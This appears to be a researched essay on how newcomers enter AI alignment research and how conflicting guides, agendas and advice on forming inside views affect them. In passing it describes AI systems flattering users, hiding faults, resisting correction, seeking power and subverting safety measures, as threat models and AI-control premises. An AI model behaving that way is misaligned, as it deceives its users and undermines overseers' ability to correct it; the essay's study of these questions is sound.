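# What conflicting accounts of the alignment problem cost newcomers to the field

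## How people enter alignment research and where the difficulty arises

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by programming their behaviour line by line, and a system can score well without learning the aim behind the score. A chatbot trained on people's approval, for example, may learn to tell people what they like to hear. People usually notice and correct such faults in weak systems. Researchers worry that more capable systems could hide a fault or resist correction, but they disagree about how likely that is, how it would happen and what work done now would help.

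People who want to join the field encounter conflicting accounts of the alignment problem early. Courses, reading lists and essays differ on what alignment is, what its parts are and which parts matter most. These differences may slow newcomers down or steer them towards some kinds of work over others, but they may also benefit them.

### The usual route in

The field is small but has grown fast. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, estimates that a few dozen people were working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. These figures include policy work as well as technical research.

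A common first step is an introductory course, often from BlueDot Impact, which has reached more than 7,000 people, according to 80,000 Hours. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* takes about thirty hours, over either six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then discuss the material on a video call with around eight peers and a facilitator. After that, people read on their own or take a skills course such as ARENA, which teaches the machine-learning engineering that much of the research needs. The next step is a mentored fellowship, which may lead to a grant or a job.

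The forum post *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) describes this route as a ladder that starts with self-study and hackathons, then moves up through structured courses and a first supervised project to the competitive fellowships. The programmes were sorted partly by feel, and one commenter called a grouping "wild", so the rungs are approximate. The post also draws on rejection letters from about twenty organisations. Almost half of the letters refer the applicant to BlueDot, which sends many people back to a step they have already taken.

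Most applicants to the more advanced programmes are rejected. MATS, a ten-week fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, offers a mentor, a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing in its call for autumn 2026 (MATS, 2026). For the summer round, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7%. Pivotal, another research fellowship, reports acceptance rates of 1 to 5% at programmes like its own and about 3% for itself. Despite these low acceptance rates, 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train newcomers, that about 2,000 research fellows will pass through such programmes in 2026. Even if some people take two fellowships and are counted twice, one year's intake is about as large as the whole field was in 2025.

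Newcomers also have to choose a line of work when they apply for a fellowship. Applicants to MATS pick research streams, each tied to particular mentors and their projects, and the programme compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. They can apply to as many streams as they like within the tracks that accept them. But they may be choosing with only thirty hours of coursework and whatever they have read since, whereas a doctoral applicant usually has a degree in the subject.

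### What there is to choose between

Even people with years of experience in machine learning can enter alignment research without knowing its vocabulary. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. A third had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, a standard topic in alignment research.

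A research agenda is a line of work with a shared aim and shared methods. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the internals of a neural network to work out what computation it performs. In scalable oversight, they look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for human supervisors to check directly. Evaluations are tests of what a system can do and tends to do, and their main concern is dangerous abilities. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for any system to have goals and beliefs and to act on them, mostly done without experiments on present-day models. There are many other agendas, and programmes differ in which they back. OpenAI's (2026) fellowship announcement lists priorities that include safety evaluation, robustness, agentic oversight and high-severity misuse. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention interpretability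 or agent foundations.

To judge a research agenda, a newcomer needs some idea of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. A description of how this could happen is called a threat model. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda sketches one in which training leaves a network pursuing an objective other than the one its developers trained it on. The network then has a reason to seek power, because power would help it achieve that objective. Nanda wrote the essay while working at Anthropic, after two years of finding his way into the field.

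A theory of change is the series of steps by which a piece of research would reduce a risk. In interpretability, for example, researchers might learn to read a model's objectives from its internals, and a company could then find a bad objective before release and retrain the model or hold it back. Any of these steps can fail. The company might ignore the finding, or the method might work only on small models. As a newcomer, Nanda regularly asked researchers for their theory of change. Years later, as head of an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, he told 80,000 Hours that safety people love to ask how, concretely, a line of work will lead to good outcomes, and that predicting the future is pretty hard.

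An inside view is a belief someone holds because they can follow the argument for it, regardless of who else believes it. A newcomer who can go through the power-seeking argument above, say where it is weakest and explain why they still accept it has an inside view on that threat model. Deference is holding a belief, or choosing work, because people one trusts endorse it. Nanda says he has not thought much about biosecurity and is happy to defer to Greg Lewis on it. He treats inside views and deference as ends of a spectrum. His own detailed account of power-seeking still took several things on trust, including that human-level AI will arrive and that deep learning will produce it.

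Forecasters use "inside view" and "outside view" differently from people around alignment. In forecasting, taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the case at hand, and taking the outside view means predicting from how similar cases turned out. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* traces this usage to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A student estimating a thesis deadline could take the inside view by adding up the chapters, or the outside view by looking up how long past students took. Nanda describes the contrast more bluntly, as badly calibrated intuition against base rates, and notes that forecasters prefer the outside view while people around alignment tend to praise the inside one. Someone who reads both literatures can therefore find the same terms used to give opposite advice.

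People use "inside view" and "outside view" even less consistently in conversation. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) collected the uses he had heard over two years. People called deferring to a large crowd "outside view" and deferring to the few people they trust most "inside view", though the latter is close to the reverse of what Nanda means by the term. Kokotajlo wanted people to drop both terms, but they are still in use, and in advice to newcomers "form an inside view" nearly always has Nanda's meaning.

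### Four possible costs and one possible benefit

An onboarding cost is the time and money a person spends, and the distress and misdirected work they go through, before contributing to a field. Every technical field has one. Conflicting accounts of the alignment problem could raise it in four ways, and each needs its own evidence because a person can experience one without the others.

The most obvious burden on newcomers is the time they spend surveying the field. Nanda believed he had to work out which research directions were useful before he graduated and took a permanent post, but the experts he might have learned from contradicted one another. It is hard to say how much of this time is wasted. Someone who spends three months comparing research agendas has wasted time only if they would have chosen equally well after one, and some of that reading is part of learning any subject.

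Distress can also lead newcomers to give up. Nanda describes "paralysing uncertainty and anxiety" and says that he almost abandoned the attempt. His distress had several possible causes, since he was also facing a change of skills, a choice between a PhD and industry, and a safe alternative in quantitative finance that he knew he would enjoy. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that repeated rejections can discourage people into leaving altogether, so when someone quits after several rejections, that is poor evidence about the effect of conflicting reading lists.

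A newcomer who pieces a project together from two incompatible accounts might also end up testing an assumption that neither camp relies on. Nobody then builds on the result, even if it is sound. Nanda thinks some of his own early research was not particularly useful, but he is relaxed about it because he regards trying things as the way to form views. He does not blame the guides for it either. Learning to do research involves some fruitless projects anyway, so only the extra ones that the confusion causes should be attributed to the conflicting accounts.

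Finally, a person can choose an agenda for the wrong reason, meaning one that has no bearing on whether the work would help but that the person treats as if it did. Nanda gives charisma, status and credentials as examples of bad grounds for adopting someone's opinion, but he defends choosing a project because it suits one's skills. It is hard to collect evidence about these motives because they look the same from outside. Two people may join the same interpretability team, one after weighing the alternatives and the other because the tutorial was good.

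Seeing the disagreement may also help newcomers judge better. Nanda reasoned that if capable people hold contradictory views, some of them must be wrong, and so he felt free to disagree with people of high standing. Someone who has met only one account may start sooner and with more confidence, but never find out which of its assumptions other researchers reject. A month saved at the start could be outweighed by three years spent on an agenda the person would have dropped after hearing the objections.

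### Two claims and the test they need

Two claims need testing. The first is that conflicting accounts of the alignment problem make newcomers take longer to contribute or cause more of them to leave. The second is that these accounts push newcomers towards legible work, meaning work whose entry point, progress and results are easy for others to see and judge. For example, a new evaluation can produce a score within weeks, while an attempt to define what it is for a system to have a goal may produce nothing an outsider could grade for years. Supposedly, people who cannot tell which statement of the problem is right choose projects by whether they can tell that the work is going well.

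The two claims can conflict. Someone who stops comparing agendas and takes the project with the clearest tutorial will start early. In a study that measured only speed, this would count as success, even if the person had picked the project for the wrong reason.

Competition for places could also explain any drift toward legible agendas. It rewards visible output whatever the reading lists contain, and the rejection letters that *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* draws on commonly advise people to publish or otherwise work in public. A concentration of newcomers in those agendas would therefore not show that confusion led them there.

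A clean test would give some newcomers one account and comparable newcomers several conflicting ones. In an introductory course, researchers could assign readings to discussion groups by lottery, keeping the hours of reading and the quality of discussion the same for everyone. The single account would have to vary from group to group. Otherwise, if every one-account group read an essay that put interpretability first and then went into interpretability, the study would show only that people follow what they read. Over the next year or two, the researchers would record who left, when each person finished something that others used, and which agenda they joined. Raters who did not know what anyone had read would grade how legible the work was. To help measure the possible benefit of conflicting accounts, they could also grade each participant's answer to a question such as what the best objection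 to their own agenda is.

Such a study would need a fair number of people. Suppose that 40% of those who read one account are doing alignment work eighteen months later, against 30% of those who read several. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the standard formula for the size of each arm is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

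which here gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 people. The true requirement would be higher, because people who discuss the readings together influence one another. A single fellowship cohort of a hundred or so is too small. A course that has reached thousands is not.

As of October 2026, searches of preprints and the wider web find no study of this kind. Even much weaker comparisons are missing. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants, a matched control or any randomisation. It proposes comparing applicants who just made the cut with those who just missed it, and checking who works full time on AI safety eighteen months later. This would be inexpensive because the programmes already have the scores. It would show whether admission helps, but it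 could not isolate the effect of the readings, because admission also brings a mentor, money and contacts.

A commenter on the audit suggested assigning applicants to programmes at random. This would come closer to isolating the effect of the reading, although programmes differ in many other ways. Other commenters worried that admitting people by lottery would be unfair to the strongest applicants. That objection has little force against varying a reading list, because nobody would lose a place.

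The closest thing to an experiment is part of Field's survey. Each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random: a summary of alignment worries by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that left out existential risk and served as the baseline. Before and after reading, they rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Each passage had fewer than thirty readers on average, so the comparison could easily miss a modest effect, and only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part. The design is also far from a test of how conflicting accounts affect newcomers. The participants already had training or careers in machine learning, each read only one passage and so met no conflict between accounts,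 and Field measured their opinions straight afterwards, too soon for anyone to have changed what they worked on.

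## How introductory guides and research overviews contradict one another

Nobody has measured how conflicting accounts affect readers, but anyone can compare the accounts. A newcomer in 2026 will probably come across an annual review of research agendas, a course syllabus or two, and an essay by someone who thinks most of the field is working on the wrong thing. Some conflicts between these texts disappear once the reader knows the vocabulary, while others come from opposite beliefs about systems that nobody has built yet.

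### How the texts divide the field

The fullest overview is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual review. It sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into roughly 70 research agendas. The main division is between black-box work, which shapes or checks a model's behaviour without looking inside, and white-box work, which studies the internals. Other headings cover systems designed with safety guarantees, plans to have AI do the alignment work, and evaluations.

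A reader could mistake the review's headcounts for a ranking of the agendas, which it doesn't provide. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full time on iterative alignment, its name for training models towards better outputs. It estimates that between one and five work on a project to find out how the brain produces social instincts, so that an AI could have something similar. The review leaves out misuse, policy and strategy. Its writers tried to include early-stage work but admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. They make no single assumption about future AI, and they label many agendas by how bad a situation each one targets, from average to worst-case.

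*Methodology*, the page on how the team made the review, gives little support for treating the headings as the natural structure of the field. The team searched a year of preprints for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", and added papers by about 120 safety researchers and posts from two forums. A language model sorted the results first, and people then reclassified them by hand. Automatic clustering did not work well, so the team chose the main division themselves. A year earlier, they had divided the field into "control" and "understanding". An agenda can be listed because of shared methods, shared aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The writers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in almost any of them. They also found few technical critiques and suspect that they missed many, so the absence of critiques in an entry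 does not show that the agenda has withstood criticism. The page lists eighteen other reviews and maps, any of which a newcomer could have read first.

BlueDot Impact's course follows the order in which a company might handle a model. After an introduction, its four central units, as listed in *Unit 1*, are "Training safer models", "Detecting danger", "Understanding AI" and "Minimising harm". Training gets only slightly more time than the others, at three hours and 25 minutes. Each of the others takes a little over two and a half hours if a participant reads about safety testing at one company rather than all four. No unit title mentions agent foundations. The sequence suits a future in which dangerous AI is a trained model that its developers can test and inspect before much goes wrong. On the course page, BlueDot promises participants a map of the field and help in finding the problems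 "you're best positioned to work on", which puts a person's skills ahead of any judgement about which problem matters most.

Three years earlier, BlueDot Impact had organised the subject differently. Two early units of its *AI Alignment (2023)* course are named after ways that training can go wrong. One is reward misspecification, in which developers reward something other than what they want. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it elsewhere. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group run by MAIA, a student group at MIT, also has units on problems of this kind. It goes from trends in AI progress to "outer" and "inner" alignment, and it includes AI policy, which the annual review omits. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, spends a week on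 agent foundations or something close to it, covering mathematical models of agency and the question of when a system would seek power or accept correction.

Essays that dispute the field's direction divide it in another way. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares explains why current research proposals neglect what he calls the sharp left turn. This is a point at which a system's abilities suddenly carry over to a wide range of new tasks but its alignment does not, so safeguards that had worked until then fail. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he gives priority to the problem of aiming a powerful system at anything at all, which he thinks is harder than deciding where to aim it. He thinks almost nobody works on the problems he considers most central.

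Soares wrote both posts in 2022, before ChatGPT, but others still make the complaint. According to the more recent *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, only a tiny fraction of the field works on the main bottlenecks, partly because of funding incentives and partly because most people find empirical science more rewarding.

### Wording, priorities and assumptions

Some of these conflicts are only about words, and a glossary would quickly settle them. The 2023 unit "Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence" and the MIT unit "Outer Alignment" have the same main subject, and MAIA lists "reward misspecification" first in its description of the MIT unit. Goal misgeneralisation and inner alignment overlap similarly, although people often use "inner alignment" for deception by the model as well. According to *Methodology*, some academics say "steerability" where others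 say "alignment".

People use "alignment" both for getting today's products to behave and for getting a system far more capable than any human to do so, and newcomers can take a while to notice the difference. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* advises readers to ask "whether they're talking about aligning products or aligning superintelligence". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic titled an essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* and opened it by calling most current language models "pretty well aligned". A newcomer could think he had contradicted himself, but the two statements are consistent if the title is about models much more capable than today's.

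People who agree on the problem can still disagree about what to do first. Arb Research has one entry for reverse engineering, which aims to recover the algorithm inside a model, and another for pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools to particular safety problems "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering". It tags both entries with the same two problems, goals that misgeneralise and a superintelligence that fools its human supervisors. Reading can show a newcomer what each approach has achieved so far and how much work it takes. They must still decide how much time to risk on an approach that is unlikely to succeed, and that depends on temperament and skills as well as facts.

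Sometimes the assumptions behind two accounts can't both be true. Arb Research summarises the thinking behind iterative alignment as about ten assumptions, including that "things are generally smooth, relevant capabilities are harder than alignment". Soares holds that alignment "doesn't generalize similarly well" when a system's capabilities take off. If progress is smooth and alignment keeps pace with it, no such "sharp left turn" will happen. If one does happen, success with today's models is weak evidence about later ones. Newcomers can learn from more reading where these views differ, but not which is right, because the deciding evidence would come from systems that don't exist yet. Results from stronger models can make one view more likely in the meantime, though Soares could always answer that the turn is still ahead.

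Readers who mistake a precaution for a belief can see a contradiction between compatible approaches. Researchers in AI control, for instance, design safeguards on the supposition that a model is "misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures", as Arb Research puts it. They need not believe the model is misaligned, just as a bank that installs a vault need not believe its staff are thieves. Their work therefore doesn't contradict iterative alignment, and one person could work on both.

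### One project in three accounts

Suppose a newcomer wants to find the features inside a small language model. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for anything a person could name, because it may respond to several unrelated topics. In sparse coding, researchers treat the whole list, x, as a sum of fixed directions, of which only a few are active at once:

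x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with most of the f's equal to zero

Each direction d is a candidate feature, and f is its strength in a given passage. A researcher trains a small extra network, a sparse autoencoder, to find the directions, then looks at the passages in which each direction is strongest and gives it a name, such as "legal language".

Arb Research describes the hope behind sparse coding as a principled breakdown of a model's activations that would let people identify deception. Its entry on the method lists 44 outputs from the year, an estimated 50 to 100 people working full time, and funding from "everyone, roughly". A newcomer who read only that much might decide to train autoencoders. But the entry also lists five critiques. One reports that sparse autoencoders can "interpret" a network with random, untrained weights, and another that autoencoders trained on the same data learn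 different features. Either result makes a neat list of features weaker evidence about what the model has learned. In a third, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving the method lower priority after negative results on practical tasks.

A reader who takes these critiques seriously would probably turn to the entry on pragmatic interpretability and redesign the project. They would start with a safety problem, such as finding a hidden objective that a model was trained to have, and test whether features reveal it more reliably than a method that takes less work.

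Participants in BlueDot Impact's course meet the criticism early. In *Unit 4*, the 35 minutes of required reading on how AI thinks consist of two introductions, an interview with Nanda and an attack called *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Four of the five optional pieces are also critiques. The required readings in the unit's practical half include work on probes, simple classifiers that detect one concept in a model's activations, and on auditing models for hidden objectives. Anthropic's study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which used sparse autoencoders, is optional. Someone who followed the course would therefore learn about probes first and sparse autoencoders later, if at all.

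When participants choose a focus, the course tends to encourage them to get started. The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* include *Become a person who Actually Does Things* and a guide to making a first contribution in under a week. In a separate BlueDot Impact course, *Unit 1*, on picking a project, allows a total of ten minutes for the *Shallow review* and two other resources. The *Shallow review* describes itself as too long to read, so a participant with ten minutes can only use it as a list of options.

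The essays by Soares suggest a different choice. If a model's alignment properties break as its abilities rapidly grow, features catalogued in a small model today may have no counterpart in the more capable system that matters. The newcomer would have to explain why those features would survive the change, or drop the project for theoretical work on how to aim a system at all. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* also supports theoretical work, since it describes the research the field needs as "more like technical philosophy".

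The date of a newcomer's tutorial also matters, because even supporters of interpretability have changed their advice. In the introduction to his interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and that Nanda now thinks its most ambitious version is "probably dead", though he still values interpretability as one of several layers of protection. *The Story So Far*, a personal guide to the techniques, describes researchers giving up hope of finding one true technique. Its author finds the subject exciting again but "more intimidating than ever".

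A newcomer who reads either the review or the course could well end up on much the same project, looking for hidden objectives with simple tools. A newcomer persuaded by Soares would not, and further study of sparse autoencoders would not resolve their disagreement, which is about what any result on a present-day model is worth.

### How far senior researchers disagree

Contradictions between introductory guides matter more if experienced researchers also disagree, and *Big Picture AI Safety* is evidence that they do. Its author interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and concluded that the field is more split than an outsider might think. Seven of them expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some additions, and four expected something quite different. One of the four, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had earlier expected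 human-level AI to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go.

Seven interviewees at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought progress would likely become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, while one thought this unlikely. Their disagreement affects whether to expect gradual or sudden change. Some people named too much theoretical argument as one of the movement's mistakes, and others named too little independent thought.

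These counts are small, and the remaining interviewees did not necessarily disagree, because not every subject came up in every conversation. The sample also includes no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works. The author approached several people there, but none was available. The interviews therefore probably understate the dispute over assumptions.

The interviews show how people can set priorities without settling the facts. Two of the seven interviewees who expected human-level AI to resemble language models wanted to concentrate on that possibility however likely it was, because researchers can study language models now but not a successor that nobody has invented. Interviewees also agreed to some extent on what to do, and were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance research.

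Some senior people have since become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the 17, quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article argues against this optimism. Hubinger also disagrees with the optimists, although he too thinks well of current models. They disagree about how far good behaviour in these models is evidence about later ones, as do Soares and people who rely on iterative alignment.

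The heads of the large AI companies disagree at least as much. In Arb Research's comparison of five companies, their leaders' stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe range from about zero to 25%. The leaders had commercial reasons to sound calm or serious and may have had different events in mind, so the range is at best a rough measure of their disagreement.

### Whether the accounts overlap more than they seem to

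The courses and the annual review mostly agree, and a newcomer who reads a few of them will probably notice. BlueDot assigns the review to people choosing a project. Three of the critiques in BlueDot's interpretability unit also appear in the lists of critiques that Arb Research compiled, and the review cites Hubinger's essay against iterative alignment, so its readers can find the opposing case. The MIT group and BlueDot's older course cover much of the same ground under different names.

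The reply works less well for Soares. The review tags many entries with the classic alignment problems they might help with, and one frequent tag, "Goals misgeneralize out of distribution", is close to his worry. Many agendas therefore appear to address it. But *Methodology* explains that the tags are a best guess about what an agenda would affect if it succeeded, and Soares doubts that success on current models would carry over. Both sides can use the same list of problems and still disagree about whether anyone is working on them.

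Overlap between accounts is little help to newcomers who can't yet see it. A newcomer has to learn both "outer alignment" and "reward misspecification" before recognising that the terms name nearly the same problem, unless a teacher points it out.

Researchers might reduce this confusion by stating, next to their results, what they assume about future AI and what finding would change their minds. Many sciences need this less because experiments can weaken support for one of two rival theories. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems that worry them most, so a research agenda can be productive for years while relying on an untested assumption. Written assumptions would help a newcomer tell whether two groups differ over words, priorities or facts, though not which group is right about the facts.

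The review already does some of this with its labels for average and worst-case situations. But a list of assumptions written by outsiders can be unfair. People who train models for a living might reject several of the assumptions that Arb Research attributes to iterative alignment. Someone can also do that work to make present systems safer while expecting it to fail on later ones. Researchers would describe their own assumptions more accurately, but perhaps also more vaguely, since an assumption that could plainly turn out false is awkward to put in a grant application.

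## Arguments for and against telling newcomers to form their own view

Newcomers who notice that the guides disagree often hear that they should form their own view. *How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?*, a short web guide, calls forming an inside view "the standard advice" for aspiring researchers, policymakers, grantmakers and anyone else who makes strategic decisions about AI risk. Its reason is that people with no detailed picture of how AI could go wrong, or of what success would look like, can put great effort into training and projects that make no difference. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023), a director of MATS, condenses the advice to "Download, but don't defer", meaning that newcomers should learn how their mentors think but feel free to reject their conclusions.

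tsvibt gives a much stronger version in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, which says newcomers should study what others have learned but "defer as little as possible", above all on the background questions that determine what they investigate. tsvibt recommends reading some of the less mathematical work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, but not much more, because nobody has managed to write down what the right problems are. tsvibt offers about a decade of attempts at the problem as the only credential, and warns off anyone who mainly wants a job.

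Some people advise the opposite. *How to succeed as an early stage researcher* recommends fitting into an established paradigm, on the grounds that a beginner looking for an idea everyone else has missed is probably too inexperienced to succeed. Newcomers who look for help with the conflicting accounts therefore also find conflicting advice on how to handle them.

### Nanda's four reasons

Nanda gives four reasons for forming an inside view, but says he finds some of them unpersuasive. The obvious one is that people need true beliefs to do any good, and they can easily trust the wrong person. He is "pretty unconvinced" by this, since he can usually find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a question for longer, and he can average the views of several. In a later post he guessed that a majority vote among five respected alignment researchers would be right more often than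 the vast majority of inside views, and that picking one of the five at random and believing everything that person believes would be too.

Nanda's own test for when to defer weakens this argument. He asks how much feedback experts get from the world, and whether they would know if they were wrong. He is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. Alignment looks more like moral philosophy. Kidd describes it as having little "ground truth" compared with ordinary science, with mechanistic interpretability as a possible exception. But newcomers get even less feedback than experts, so they have reason to trust everyone less, including themselves.

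A belief taken on trust may also be harder to revise. *Dangers of deference* argues that such opinions come under pressure not to function as beliefs, which a person can plan with and update. Someone whose only reason for thinking interpretability matters is that a mentor thinks so cannot say which experimental result should change their mind, and has to wait for the mentor to change theirs.

Another reason for newcomers to form their own views is the health of the research community. A newcomer may be wrong more often than the best researchers but about different things, and so may notice a gap in an argument that everyone else accepts. Nanda considers this reason legitimate but would give it at most 5% of his effort.

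He cares most about motivation. He finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, though he describes this as his own psychology and expects other people to differ.

The remaining reason is research quality. Researchers make many small decisions every day, and making them well takes research taste, which is judgement about which questions to pursue, how to start on them and when to stop. A view of why the work matters and what is going on guides those decisions. Nanda distinguishes the quality of research from whether its agenda is useful in the end. Pure mathematicians also need research taste, and he thinks a person can do good research in some areas of AI safety without making a catastrophe any less likely.

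His final ranking puts motivation first, research quality and "impact" tied for second, and community health far behind. "Impact" isn't one of the four and presumably stands for truth, so its place is a little surprising after what he said about it. He plainly cares about motivation and research quality, and neither requires a newcomer to have compared the whole field. A person can believe in one agenda and understand it well without being able to say why nine others are worse.

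### Shah's case for research over true beliefs

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who often encourages people to build inside views, objected when Nanda, in a later post, treated truer beliefs as the obvious reason to have such views. Shah takes no side on whether deferring to experts or reasoning for oneself gets closer to the truth. He thinks that debate is mostly irrelevant to research, because researchers try to add to what people know and can't do that by copying conclusions.

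In Shah's example, a newcomer asks an expert what would be most valuable to work on, and the expert replies, "probably robustness of neural networks". Robustness means roughly that a network keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are unusual or hostile. The reply is a brief summary of the expert's detailed picture of how alignment could fail and what might prevent it. If the newcomer starts a robustness project straight away, it will probably improve a kind of robustness the expert did not mean, and be useless for alignment. Shah would have the newcomer first work out how solving robustness would reduce the risk. He advises newcomers to let senior researchers guide what they think about, rather than what they believe.

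Suppose the newcomer does this and comes to prefer impact regularisation, which means training an AI to avoid large side effects. If they had to bet on who was right, they should bet on the expert. But they have to choose a project, and here Shah supplies some rough numbers. The newcomer has perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress on robustness, which they understand poorly, and perhaps 50% on impact regularisation. Write V₁ for the value of progress on the expert's topic and V₂ for the value of progress on the newcomer's. The expert's topic is the better choice only if

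0.01 × V₁ > 0.50 × V₂, or V₁ / V₂ > 50

Shah doubts that progress on robustness is fifty times as valuable, so he would choose the topic the newcomer understands.

This conclusion holds even if the newcomer has serious doubts about their own topic. Suppose they are certain that the expert's topic matters and think their own has only a 10% chance of mattering as much. Their own project still has the higher expected value, at 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 against 0.01. The argument is much more sensitive to the 1% chance of useful progress on the expert's topic, which is a guess. If a newcomer with a shallow grasp of robustness had a 10% chance instead, the expert's topic would need to be only five times as valuable for the two projects to have equal expected value. Many people believe that agendas differ by more than that. For example, tsvibt thinks that most current work hardly counts as alignment research.

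Shah also mentions a third option, working on the expert's agenda with the expert as a mentor. He thinks this would probably do more good directly than either of the others. The expert can supply what the phrase left out and notice when the project is going wrong. If mentorship raised the newcomer's chance of success from 1% to 25%, say, the expert's topic would have to be only twice as valuable as the newcomer's own.

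Most newcomers can't get mentoring, since the mentored fellowships reject most of their applicants. Shah's arithmetic therefore implies that people without a mentor have the strongest reason to form their own view, even though they have the least help in doing so.

### Ten researchers who disagree

Nanda argues for acting on a view without being sure of it. If ten good researchers all believe different things, a newcomer who can't tell who is right should give each of them 10% credence. But he thinks the newcomer should pick one at random, adopt that person's views completely and get to work, because they will get much more research done that way. He expects this to work better than spreading their effort, even if only one of the ten is right.

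Whether newcomers do better to commit to one agenda or to split their time among several depends on how long an agenda takes to learn. Suppose exactly one of ten agendas is right, and count the time a newcomer spends doing productive work on it in one year. If learning an agenda took no time, a newcomer who picked one at random would have a 10% chance of a full productive year, which is 0.1 year on average. A newcomer who split the year evenly among all ten would also spend 0.1 year on the right one, but with certainty.

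Now let each agenda take 0.05 year to learn, or about two and a half weeks. This figure is only illustrative, and for many agendas it is probably too low. The person who commits has 0.95 productive years and a 10% chance that they go to the right agenda, for an average of 0.095. The person who splits spends half the year learning and has 0.05 year left for each agenda, so 0.05 goes to the right one. In general, someone who takes up k of the ten agendas, each with a learning cost of c, can expect

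(1 − kc) / 10

years of productive work on the right agenda. Every extra agenda makes the result worse, and with a higher learning cost it gets worse faster.

If ten newcomers each choose at random among ten agendas, there is a 0.9¹⁰ chance, about 35%, that nobody picks the right one. If they all follow the same admired researcher, that chance is 90%, and if they arrange to take one agenda each, it is zero. The difference matters to the field, but each newcomer's own odds are 10% in every case, so nobody deciding alone has a reason to prefer one way of choosing.

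The example also takes the list of ten as given. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* describes a half-joking idea of rolling a die to pick a forecaster and planning a career around that person's date for the arrival of very capable AI. The writer dropped the idea, partly because "There exists no neutral deferring". Someone has to choose the names on the die, and choosing forecasters with good track records favours different answers from choosing the heads of AI companies, who have inside information. A newcomer choosing among alignment researchers has the same difficulty, because ten names from a list of fellowship mentors would differ from the ten tsvibt would suggest.

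### When it pays to survey the field first

A reader of *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* asked how long someone going into alignment full time should spend choosing an agenda: hours, days or weeks? The ten-researcher case gives a way to think about this. A person who surveys the field for s years and then commits to one agenda has 0.95 − s productive years left in the first year. If the survey raises their chance of picking correctly to p, it pays only when

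p × (0.95 − s) > 0.095

For a three-month survey, s is 0.25 and the remaining time is 0.70 year, so p must be above 0.095 / 0.70, or about 13.6%. The survey length, like the learning cost, is illustrative. The table gives the chance a newcomer would need for other survey lengths, and for someone who expects to stay with the chosen agenda until the end of a third year.

| Time spent surveying | Chance needed, one year in all | Chance needed, three years in all |
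|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One week | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Five weeks | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| Three months | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| Six months | 21.1% | 12.0% |

A few weeks spent comparing accounts is a small share of the time anyone planning to stay will spend in the field. An increase of less than one percentage point in the chance of choosing well would justify even three months of comparison, if the person then works on that choice for most of three years. Someone with savings for only one year can spare much less time.

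All this depends on whether reading improves the odds, which it can when the guides differ only over words or priorities. Correctly ruling out three of the ten agendas would raise the chance to 14.3%, just enough to justify spending three months on reading when only a year is available. Ruling out only two would raise it to 12.5%, which is too low to justify the time.

But when the guides disagree about how future AI systems will behave, more reading may leave the newcomer at 10%. The three months of reading then reduce the expected useful work from 0.095 year to 0.07. Newcomers can't easily tell in advance which kind of disagreement they face, and they may keep reading because the question seems like it should have an answer.

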